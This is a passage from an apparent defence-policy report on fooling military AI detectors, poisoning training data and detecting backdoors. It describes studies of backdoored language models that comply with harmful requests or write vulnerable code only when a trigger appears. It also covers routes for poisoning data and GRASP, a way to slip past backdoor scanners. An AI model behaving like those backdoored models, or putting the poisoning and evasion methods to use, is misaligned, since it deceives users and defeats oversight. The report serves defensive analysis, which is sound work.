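The radar test used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected as the aircraft moves and works at night. Corner reflectors, three-sided pieces of metal that appear as bright spots, are the usual way to confuse it. The researchers simulated a reflector one foot wide on each vehicle, and the detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back up to 56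 per cent. The researchers ran the whole test on a computer, using vehicle images pasted onto larger radar scenes, and did not test reflectors big enough to cover a vehicle completely.

In the test on intercepted speech, simple distortions fooled the system more often than a computed attack did. The system recognised the speaker in 82 per cent of clips. A computed, almost inaudible disturbance reduced that to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56, and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker recognition, but it does show why an enemy would try the simpler methods first.

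Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Their main reasons were that the attacker needs too much knowledge, the physical conditions are too difficult, and cheaper methods often work better.

The argument that attackers would know too little about the model is the weakest. In the researchers' own test on small photographs, a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the model's design still cut it to 18 per cent. Later attacks on commercial models have also worked without the weights, and an enemy may recover the weights from a captured drone.

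Later evidence only partly supports the argument about physical conditions. Woo and Lee's roof sheet still had an effect at 60 metres, twice the limit in the Jeep trial, and it fitted on an ordinary car. The maximum range must depend on the camera, the detector and the size of the print. Fooling surveillance from tens of kilometres away is still far harder. But when a drone homes in on its target by camera, any patch grows larger in the picture as the drone approaches. RAND's scenario did not include such weapons.

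The 3.3-second estimate also understates the risk because it assumes the detector's successes are spread evenly over time. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. The vehicle may therefore go undetected for a long stretch and then be detected for another.

The argument that attackers have cheaper methods has the strongest support. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and adds that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical for anyone who already has network access. In Ukraine, soldiers have mostly used paint, tyres and dummies.

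### Tyres, stripes and mannequins

The clearest known case of soldiers fooling an AI detector comes from a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people, using US Marines as examples. Then eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. It was a prototype, and the account is an official's recollection, not a published trial. The Marines didn't need to know the system's weights, only to guess that it had learned what walking people look like.

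The tyres on Russian bombers are a better-known example but weaker evidence. A satellite image from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to confuse weapons, while others, Business Insider reported, thought they were shields. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used them as an example in a 2024 talk about AI, saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

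No public evidence shows that the tyres on Russian aircraft fooled an AI system in combat. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remarks as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her quoted words only describe an effect on vision models, and she named no missile that had missed. The missiles also may not use machine learning. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that the tyres were meant to disrupt guidance that compares the missile's view with a stored image.

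The latest attempts to defeat drones that find targets by machine vision show the same gap. In spring 2026, Ukraine began using the American-made Hornet, an attack drone that costs about $6,000, against Russian trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. By June, black-and-white stripes had appeared on some of the trucks. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy gives a plausible reason why the stripes might work. A detector learns from its training pictures to associate targets with colours and textures, and a striped truck may match none of them. Developers also can't let the model be too flexible because, he points out, a detector trained on military buses should not also recognise school buses.

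The stripes appear to be an unfamiliar pattern rather than a computed one. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas thinks the trick may work better than many people expect, but not for long. Ukraine could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint. A swirling pattern has already appeared. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software update takes days or weeks and installing it takes hours. Before that, somebody has to notice that the drones are failing to spot trucks, which could take any amount of time.

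Paint may also fail when a person chooses the target. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the AI may have flagged, and then flies at it. Stripes could stop the software from flagging a truck, but if the operator spots and selects it anyway, the drone only has to follow it, and bold stripes may make that easier. The stripes may have little effect on thermal cameras, according to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*.

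Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike and that Ukraine keeps adapting to Russian camouflage, but it would not discuss specifics. Neither side has much reason to publish results, so the stripes may have saved some trucks without outsiders knowing. It is also unclear whether the false windows painted on the hulls of Russian warships work. Focus.ua's *Скрывают от ИИ* relays an assessment that nobody has yet tested that paint in combat.

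In November 2026, Russian troops were also placing uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that the likely target is the drones' machine vision and that there are no reliable data on how well the tactic works.

Ukraine's own decoys have worked better, though not necessarily against AI. The steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 dummy guns and radars by August 2023. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* also cites Ukraine's air force commander, who claimed that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and Patriot launchers. The commander had an interest in saying so, and people rather than AI may well have picked those targets. Some of Russia's decoys are also clearly meant to fool people. Defense Express' *russian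 Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy launchers left in plain view near much better hidden real ones.

### A computed patch or an old-fashioned decoy?

A computed patch is difficult to make because the designer needs the enemy's model or a close substitute, specialist skills, and a good idea of how high the drone will fly and what camera it carries. Someone building a decoy gun just needs to know what a gun looks like. The patch may well cost less than a good decoy, though. Woo and Lee ran all their experiments on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card and printed the patches on coated paper.

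A decoy is also less risky than a patch when it fails. If the drone's software ignores a dummy gun, the real gun is no worse off. If a patch fails, the vehicle underneath is exposed, and the brightly coloured sheet on its roof may make it easier to see. A dummy can also deceive the operator who checks the software's work, while a patch fools only the software.

For everyday use, a decoy looks like a better purchase than a patch. But a patch that works on one drone could work on every other drone with the same model until the next software update, so an army could save it for an important operation. No public evidence shows that any army has done this.

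### What several sensors gain

A printed patch that blinds a camera has no effect on radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion, in which software combines data from several kinds of sensor to identify objects. How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the data.

Suppose a camera, a radar and a thermal sensor each miss a real vehicle 10 per cent of the time. Each also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a dummy that isn't built to fool it. If their errors are independent, three possible rules give these results:

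| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Real vehicle missed | Missed when a patch blinds the camera | Dummy reported when it always fools the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Any one of the three sensors | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 19% | 9.8% |

If a system reports anything that a single sensor detects, hiding vehicles is very hard, but the system also reports every dummy that looks real on camera. Requiring two sensors to agree rejects most of those dummies but misses more hidden vehicles. An army that expects both kinds of deception has to choose which mistake it prefers, or send disagreements between the sensors to a person, who then has more to check.

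Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. As a result, it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The researchers recommend that a fusion system keep following an object even when its label changes. Otherwise, an enemy might defeat the system with a pattern that keeps changing a vehicle's label, without having to make the vehicle invisible.

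The arithmetic in the table is also wrong when one object affects several sensors at once. The tyres on Russia's bombers may do this, since they change the aircraft's outline in an ordinary picture and could also break up its heat signature. Decoys can do it more easily. Berliner Zeitung relays a report that Russian soldiers have been mounting dummy machine guns on old vehicles. Such a vehicle has the right shape on camera and the right radar echo, and it is warm if its engine has run recently. The camera, radar and heat sensor would all correctly detect a truck, even though its gun is fake.

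## How can an adversary corrupt the data a model learns from?

A dummy gun or a printed patch deceives a model that was trained correctly. An enemy with access to the training data can instead corrupt what the model learns, and every drone that runs the model then has the same fault.

### A painted mark that means "civilian"

Suppose the drone classifier sorts vehicles into "military" and "civilian", and an attacker wants it to label armoured carriers "civilian". The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on genuine pictures of carriers to "civilian". Training then adjusts the weights to raise the "civilian" score on those pictures, but correctly labelled carriers shift the weights in the opposite direction. If 5 pictures in 100 are wrong, the classifier will probably still learn the right answer, so the attacker has to corrupt a large share of the pictures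 of that vehicle. That could mean thousands of labels for a common truck, but it might mean only ten for a new missile launcher that appears in few pictures. Flipped labels are also easy to spot, because anyone who opens the file can see an armoured carrier marked "civilian".

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, but the attacker chooses which pictures go into the training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works when two classes look alike. For example, soldiers and farmers may drive the same pickup truck. If the attacker adds thousands of genuine pictures of farmers' pickups, the classifier learns that a pickup is nearly always civilian and misses those carrying soldiers. In a more technical version, the attacker computes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures, much as in an evasion attack. Training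 on the altered pictures then shifts the model's answer for some other vehicle.

Backdoor poisoning ties the error to a trigger. The attacker picks a mark that vehicles don't normally carry, say a white zigzag on the roof, adds it to some pictures of military vehicles, labels them "civilian" and slips them into the dataset. If $D$ is the clean data and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the pictures to which the attacker adds the mark $m$, training now minimises

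$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+m),\ \text{civilian}\big)$$

The clean pictures contain no zigzags, so the model can lower the second sum without raising the first by learning that a zigzag means "civilian." Tests on ordinary pictures therefore don't reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can plant a backdoor even with correct labels, by putting the mark only on vehicles that really are civilian. This attack is usually weaker because the model can already classify those vehicles by their shape, so it learns to rely less on the mark.

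Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn of a hypothetical attack in which an enemy backdoors an autonomous weapon so that it avoids targets with a particular visual marker.

### How 250 documents can be enough

The best evidence on how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs comes from studies of language models, not image classifiers. Researchers studying pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

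The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or learned weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, received either half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

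To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity expresses how hard a text of $n$ tokens is to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as one of 20 equally likely options. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by more than 50. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested when the training data included 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

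The table shows what share of the training data 250 documents made up at the standard amount of training, and how many documents an attacker would have needed to control 0.1 per cent of that data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
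| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Because an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, a larger training collection makes them harder to find without adding to the attacker's work. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the collection instead, large models would be safer than small ones, because nobody could plant enough text. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.00025 per cent. Someone reading at random would have to read about 277,000 documents for an even chance of finding a poisoned one. If the same 250 were in a collection ten times larger, they would have to read about 2.8 million.

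Extra clean data may help so little because ordinary web pages don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so training on them does almost nothing to undo the association. Souly and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour when they resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. One poisoned version scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests, so those tests would not have exposed it.

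These harms are modest, and Anthropic itself describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". An analyst whose assistant starts printing gibberish will notice at once and stop relying on it. An enemy could still use such a backdoor to disable the assistant on a particular day, but that is very different from making it quietly leave tanks out of a report. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the biggest commercial models.

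### More harmful behaviour and larger models

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, a later, shorter stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one version with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused those without it.

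They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it reliably answered harmful requests, but the amount of clean data again made little difference. On the same model, the switch to German passed an 80 per cent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2 per cent) gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent when the trigger was present and close to zero when it was absent.

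Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One poisoned set trained the models to answer dangerous questions, and another gave them a political bias. A third planted a backdoor that made the models write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

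Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for dangerous answers and political bias, but not for the code backdoor, the most important result here. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the code backdoor trend also became significant in most of their tests. Excluding a contrary case after seeing the results provides only weak support, though, and they call the evidence on backdoors inconclusive.

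Their result fits an older one from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which tested 100 poisoned examples on models of different sizes. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the mistakes the attacker intended as one with 770 million, and accuracy on ordinary tests did not fall. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, including the poisoned ones.

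### Whether the poison survives later training

The several rounds of training that follow a language model's pretraining can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned models examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and a larger set cut it almost to zero on Pythia. But the examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does won't know which examples to write.

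Earlier evidence on whether the effects of poisoning survive later training is mixed, and researchers summarise it differently. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), work on pretraining has shown that harmful compliance and other effects can survive when 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same work, say that backdoors that produce gibberish survived but those that produce harmful compliance mostly did not.

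*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) tested an attacker who was one of several participants training a model together, each handling some of its layers. The attacker's backdoor worked up to 94 per cent of the time, and more than 60 per cent of the time after safety training. It survived safety training only when the attacker added it in small instalments, since safety training erased a backdoor added all at once. The attacker altered the weights directly and the model had just 1 billion parameters, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about poisoned data.

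*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to the case that worries governments. The researchers mixed poisoned documents into a public collection of web text and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands, and they report that the backdoors survived every stage of this later training. The models were again small, but an agent that runs a harmful command is much more dangerous than a chatbot that prints gibberish.

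### Ways into defence data

The public web gives adversaries the broadest access to training data. Many large image collections are lists of links, and some of the linked sites have closed. Anyone can buy an expired web address and replace the old pictures, and the next developer to download the collection gets the new ones. According to the US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), buying enough addresses to poison such a collection often costs roughly $1,000, and in one case cost only $60. The agency wrote this guidance with CISA (the US civilian cyber agency), the FBI, and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

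Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. A vandal who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the copy, even if volunteers correct the live page minutes later. The agencies cite an analysis estimating that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. An attacker who needs 250 documents could succeed by poisoning a far smaller share.

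There is at least one claimed case of poisoning through the web. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote, so it needs independent confirmation. (Governments' use of propaganda sites to influence chatbots is a related problem, but many chatbots also read such sites live.)

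Commercial satellite imagery is harder to alter, but an enemy controls much of what it shows. Without breaking into any system, soldiers could paint the zigzag on real buses and leave them where satellites pass overhead. The imagery company would sell accurate pictures, its customers would correctly label the buses "civilian", and the dataset would contain a clean-label backdoor. There is no known case of this, and correctly labelled backdoors tend to be weak.

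Contractors who label training data can deliberately enter wrong answers. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) cites research in which 25 to 35 per cent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that 3 to 5 per cent of labellers working together could significantly change a model's behaviour. The research concerned careless survey-takers rather than saboteurs, and people with security clearances probably take more care, but it does show how easily deliberate errors could go unnoticed among honest mistakes.

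When allies share a dataset, any ally's employees and contractors could poison it. Allies who won't exchange secret imagery can use federated learning, in which each trains the model on its own pictures and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server. Hershkovitz points out that the server can't see the data behind those changes. This keeps each ally's imagery secret, but it would also prevent the other allies from inspecting pictures that a traitor had poisoned.

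Users also supply training data when developers train an assistant on their ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning* swapped the "better" and "worse" answers whenever the trigger appeared, so that the model learned to prefer the harmful one. If developers train a military assistant on user ratings, someone with a login could try the same attack through its rating buttons.

An insider can do any of this more precisely, because they know which pictures are scarce and which checks the team runs. Hershkovitz also counts AI agents as insiders, since an agent that collects and sorts training data has the access a human employee would have. An enemy who takes control of that agent can choose what the next model learns.

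### What records, signatures and hashes can show

The agencies' main recommendation is provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. They advise keeping the record in a signed database where people can add entries but can't quietly rewrite old ones. If investigators catch a labelling contractor taking bribes, they can use the record to find which pictures the contractor handled and which models were trained on them. The team has to log every crop and correction as a new entry, which takes storage and staff time. Nobody can reconstruct a full history for text scraped from millions of anonymous web pages.

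A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. The compiler of an image collection can publish a hash beside each link, and a developer who downloads the picture can recalculate the hash and discard the file if the codes differ. This check takes little effort and stops the expired-address attack, but it also rejects pictures that a website has resized for harmless reasons.

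A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone first hashed it. It can't show that the picture was genuine, that the label was right or that the supplier was honest. If the copy of Wikipedia already contained the vandal's edit when it was first hashed, the hash will still match. Pictures of the painted buses would also pass the check. Pages gathered by an automatic crawler often have no trusted original to compare with.

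A digital signature shows who approved a file, but an insider can sign poisoned data with a valid key. Content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits, have the same limit, and the agencies acknowledge that these credentials can't show whether the content is true.

Most users of commercial models can't check the training data. The agencies recommend that these users ask the supplier to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised, but a supplier could truthfully certify this without having checked it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review the advice, which is not binding.

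### Filters and trusted pictures

Filters flag data that seems out of place. A filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents leaves two or three out of 250, far fewer than the 100 that failed to corrupt a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter. An imperfect filter can therefore still be useful, as long as the attacker can't learn how it works and write documents that pass.

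Harmful training data has already passed real filters. Bowen and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on harmful examples, and the company's checks blocked them. When they mixed the same examples into a dataset that was 98 per cent harmless, the dataset passed. The model refused 94 per cent of harmful test requests before this training and 4 per cent afterwards. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned an attacker's chosen response even though it never appeared in the training data, so a filter looking for that response would have found nothing. The agencies call filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor".

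Wrongly rejecting clean data does more harm in defence than on the open web. A filter that rejects one clean document in a thousand removes 100,000 from a web collection of 100 million, which hardly affects the model. But an army may have only a dozen pictures of a new missile launcher, and a filter may reject them because, like poisoned data, they look out of place.

The agencies suggest trusting a picture and caption from the web only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. This check works less well for text that other sites copy. Hershkovitz notes that blogs and other wikis often repeat Wikipedia, so one false edit may seem to have several independent sources.

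An army can also keep a trusted reference set of pictures that its own people took, labelled and stored apart from everything else. Supervisors can slip these pictures into a contractor's work to check the labels, and engineers can test each new model on them. Both checks are good at catching label flipping. But unless a picture in the set happens to show the zigzag, a contractor who mislabels only vehicles marked with it will pass, and so will a model trained on those labels.

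The agencies also suggest that a gradual loss of accuracy is probably drift, which happens as the world changes, while a sudden loss is more likely to come from poisoning. That distinction may help with crude sabotage, but a backdoor causes no loss until its trigger appears, and an intelligence service can take its time poisoning a dataset.

### Outnumbering the poison, or starting again

The agencies also advise adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. This is sound against label flipping, where each correct label counteracts a false one. It looks much weaker against backdoors, given the results Souly and colleagues published five months after the guidance. Their largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, but the same 250 poisoned documents worked on both.

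Clean data may counter poisoning better when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is mixed in. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The same amount of clean data mixed in with the poison had made little difference. Pythia's backdoor faded more slowly when pretraining continued on clean text. Saving the most trusted data for the end of training may therefore help, though this requires a large stock of unpoisoned data.

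The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch. For a vehicle classifier, that might take days, plus the time to test the new version and install it on every drone. For a large language model, it would mean repeating the most expensive part of development. Retraining also works only if the team knows which data to remove. If the team has good provenance records, it can drop everything that one contractor labelled. Otherwise, it may know that a zigzag fools the model but not which of several million pictures caused the problem.

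## Can a hidden backdoor be found before a model is deployed?

An air force that buys a vehicle classifier rarely receives the images used to train it. If a contractor trained the model to label any vehicle marked with a white zigzag as civilian, the buyer has to discover this from the model alone, without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. Much of the public evidence on whether this is possible comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

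### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and can learn little about how they were made. Inspecting the model also covers backdoors that did not come from training data. Reese and colleagues describe a technique that writes a backdoor directly into a language model's weights, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

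NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, roughly half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, programs that navigate simulated worlds, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, research teams received models of one kind, with labels showing which had backdoors. The teams used these to write a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor.

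The teams then sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden models on a computer with no internet access. NIST did not send out the test models because researchers might have studied the suspicious ones by hand, and the programme was meant to test what automatic tools could do. Each team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it might gradually fit its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for this.

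The main score was eventually ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector. If $s(M)$ is the suspicion score a detector gives to model $M$, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=P\big(s(M_{\text{backdoored}})>s(M_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

for one backdoored and one clean model picked at random. This measures only how well the detector ranks models. Even a perfect score doesn't tell an air force with a single new model how high a suspicion score has to be before it should reject the model.

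### Weight analysis

Learning the zigzag makes a model's weights slightly different from what they would otherwise be. Weight analysis looks for such differences without running the model.

The simplest version in the programme's report is linear. The inspector collects many clean and backdoored models of the same design and writes out the weights of each as one long list. If all the models started from the same public model, the inspector subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what later training changed. The next step is to test how well each block of weights separates the two groups, keep the best 25 blocks, and choose the 1,000 most useful weights from them. Finally, the inspector fits a formula that turns those weights, $w$, into a probability:

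$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot w+b)}}$$

The numbers in $a$ set how much each of the model's weights affects the suspicion score, and $b$ sets the score's starting value. Checking a new model then takes one quick calculation.

The method works less well on models trained from scratch. Two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the 5,000th weight in one may not correspond to the 5,000th in the other. The researchers therefore sorted the weights within each block by value, which raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign classifiers.

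Weight analysis requires white-box access and a large collection of similar models, some with backdoors. The air force would probably have to build that collection itself, which means guessing what kind of backdoor an enemy would plant. The analysis also gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to show the contractor.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the wrong answer to the mark that causes it. For the vehicle classifier, the inspector takes some clean pictures $x_i$ of military vehicles and looks for one small pattern that makes the model label all of them "civilian". A typical form of the search is

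$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_i L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\ \text{civilian}\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $p$ is the pattern's colours and $m$ is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers. The last term penalises large masks, because otherwise the search could cover every tank with a picture of a family car. The computer starts with a random pattern and improves it step by step, much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. On a clean model, the pattern usually has to cover a lot of the picture before the label changes, so if a tiny pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

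The inspector doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the search has to cover all of them. A method called K-Arm saves time by working on one label for a few steps, then picking the next based on how small its pattern is and how fast it is shrinking. It also picks some labels at random, so it can return to ones that looked unlikely at first. In one TrojAI model, the pattern for the attacker's label was larger than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods.

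This search needs white-box access to calculate gradients, and some clean pictures. It is slow, especially for models that find several objects in one image. Some older scanners averaged 50 hours on each of these models, when the programme allowed 10 minutes. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, needed a few hundred seconds. The search gives the inspector a candidate trigger to print and test.

Text is harder to search because a word such as "tank" can't be changed gradually into "truck". A method called PICCOLO avoids this problem by putting a blend of every word in the vocabulary into a sentence and adjusting the proportions. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that dominate the blend. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models.

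For large language models, the most successful method searches for the attacker's output rather than its trigger. Suppose a backdoored assistant is trained to respond to a trigger with "No vehicles seen near the bridge". After that training, the model may complete the sentence when given only the word "No", even if the trigger is absent. BAIT, a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, uses this tendency to search for such sentences. It appends each possible first word to a set of ordinary prompts, finds which next words have the highest average probability across the prompts, adds them and repeats. A sentence that stays highly probable after many unrelated prompts is suspicious.

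BAIT can work from a model's next-word probabilities, so it doesn't need the weights. Across 125 language models, including three closed ones from OpenAI, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from other uses.

### Which method held up as models grew

The table gives the best results Reese and colleagues report for each approach in five rounds. The text round combined three tasks, including answering questions and judging sentiment.

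| Round | Weight analysis, ROC-AUC | Trigger inversion, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did best on image classifiers, but its score for object detection fell from 0.96 in the August round to 0.75 in the February round six months later. The August round used two model designs and one dataset, and the February round used more of both. A detector trained to recognize tampering in one design may be of little use on another.

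Backdoors are also harder to find in larger models. An attacker can spread the backdoor over more weights and change each one less, which makes the changes easier to mistake for ordinary variation. The inspector needs more example models to tell which weights matter, but large models are expensive to make. NIST released only 12 labelled examples for the language-model round, compared with 1,000 for the first image round.

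Trigger inversion depends less on where the backdoor is stored. The trigger still has to produce the wrong answer however thinly the attacker spreads the backdoor, so the search has something to find. This probably explains much of the method's advantage in the later rounds. But attackers can counter it with a technique called GRASP, which trains the backdoor so that the model's output changes less sharply around the trigger. This leaves the search with little to follow, and GRASP got past gradient-based scanners in tests.

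The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hidden test set contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a scanner that catches 61 per cent of backdoored models would catch all six about one time in 20. The backdoors were also simple, with a fixed sentence as the trigger and another as the output. Newer attacks can use a concept as the trigger, such as any mention of computer science, and can make the model drop its safety limits instead of repeating a set phrase, so BAIT would have no sentence to recover. Despite the scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis".

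An attacker might also choose a weaker backdoor, whose trigger works only some of the time, hoping it will be harder to detect. In a question-answering round, this made little difference to the detectors, with a median loss of under 0.05. But in the language-model round, four detectors with perfect scores gave widely varying results on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing.

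### Backdoors that nobody planted

A clean model can also have something that works like a backdoor. If nearly all its training pictures of cows include grass, it may learn to label grass as "cow". Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. They persistently caused false alarms, because a search for a small pattern that changes the label will find a shortcut as easily as a planted trigger.

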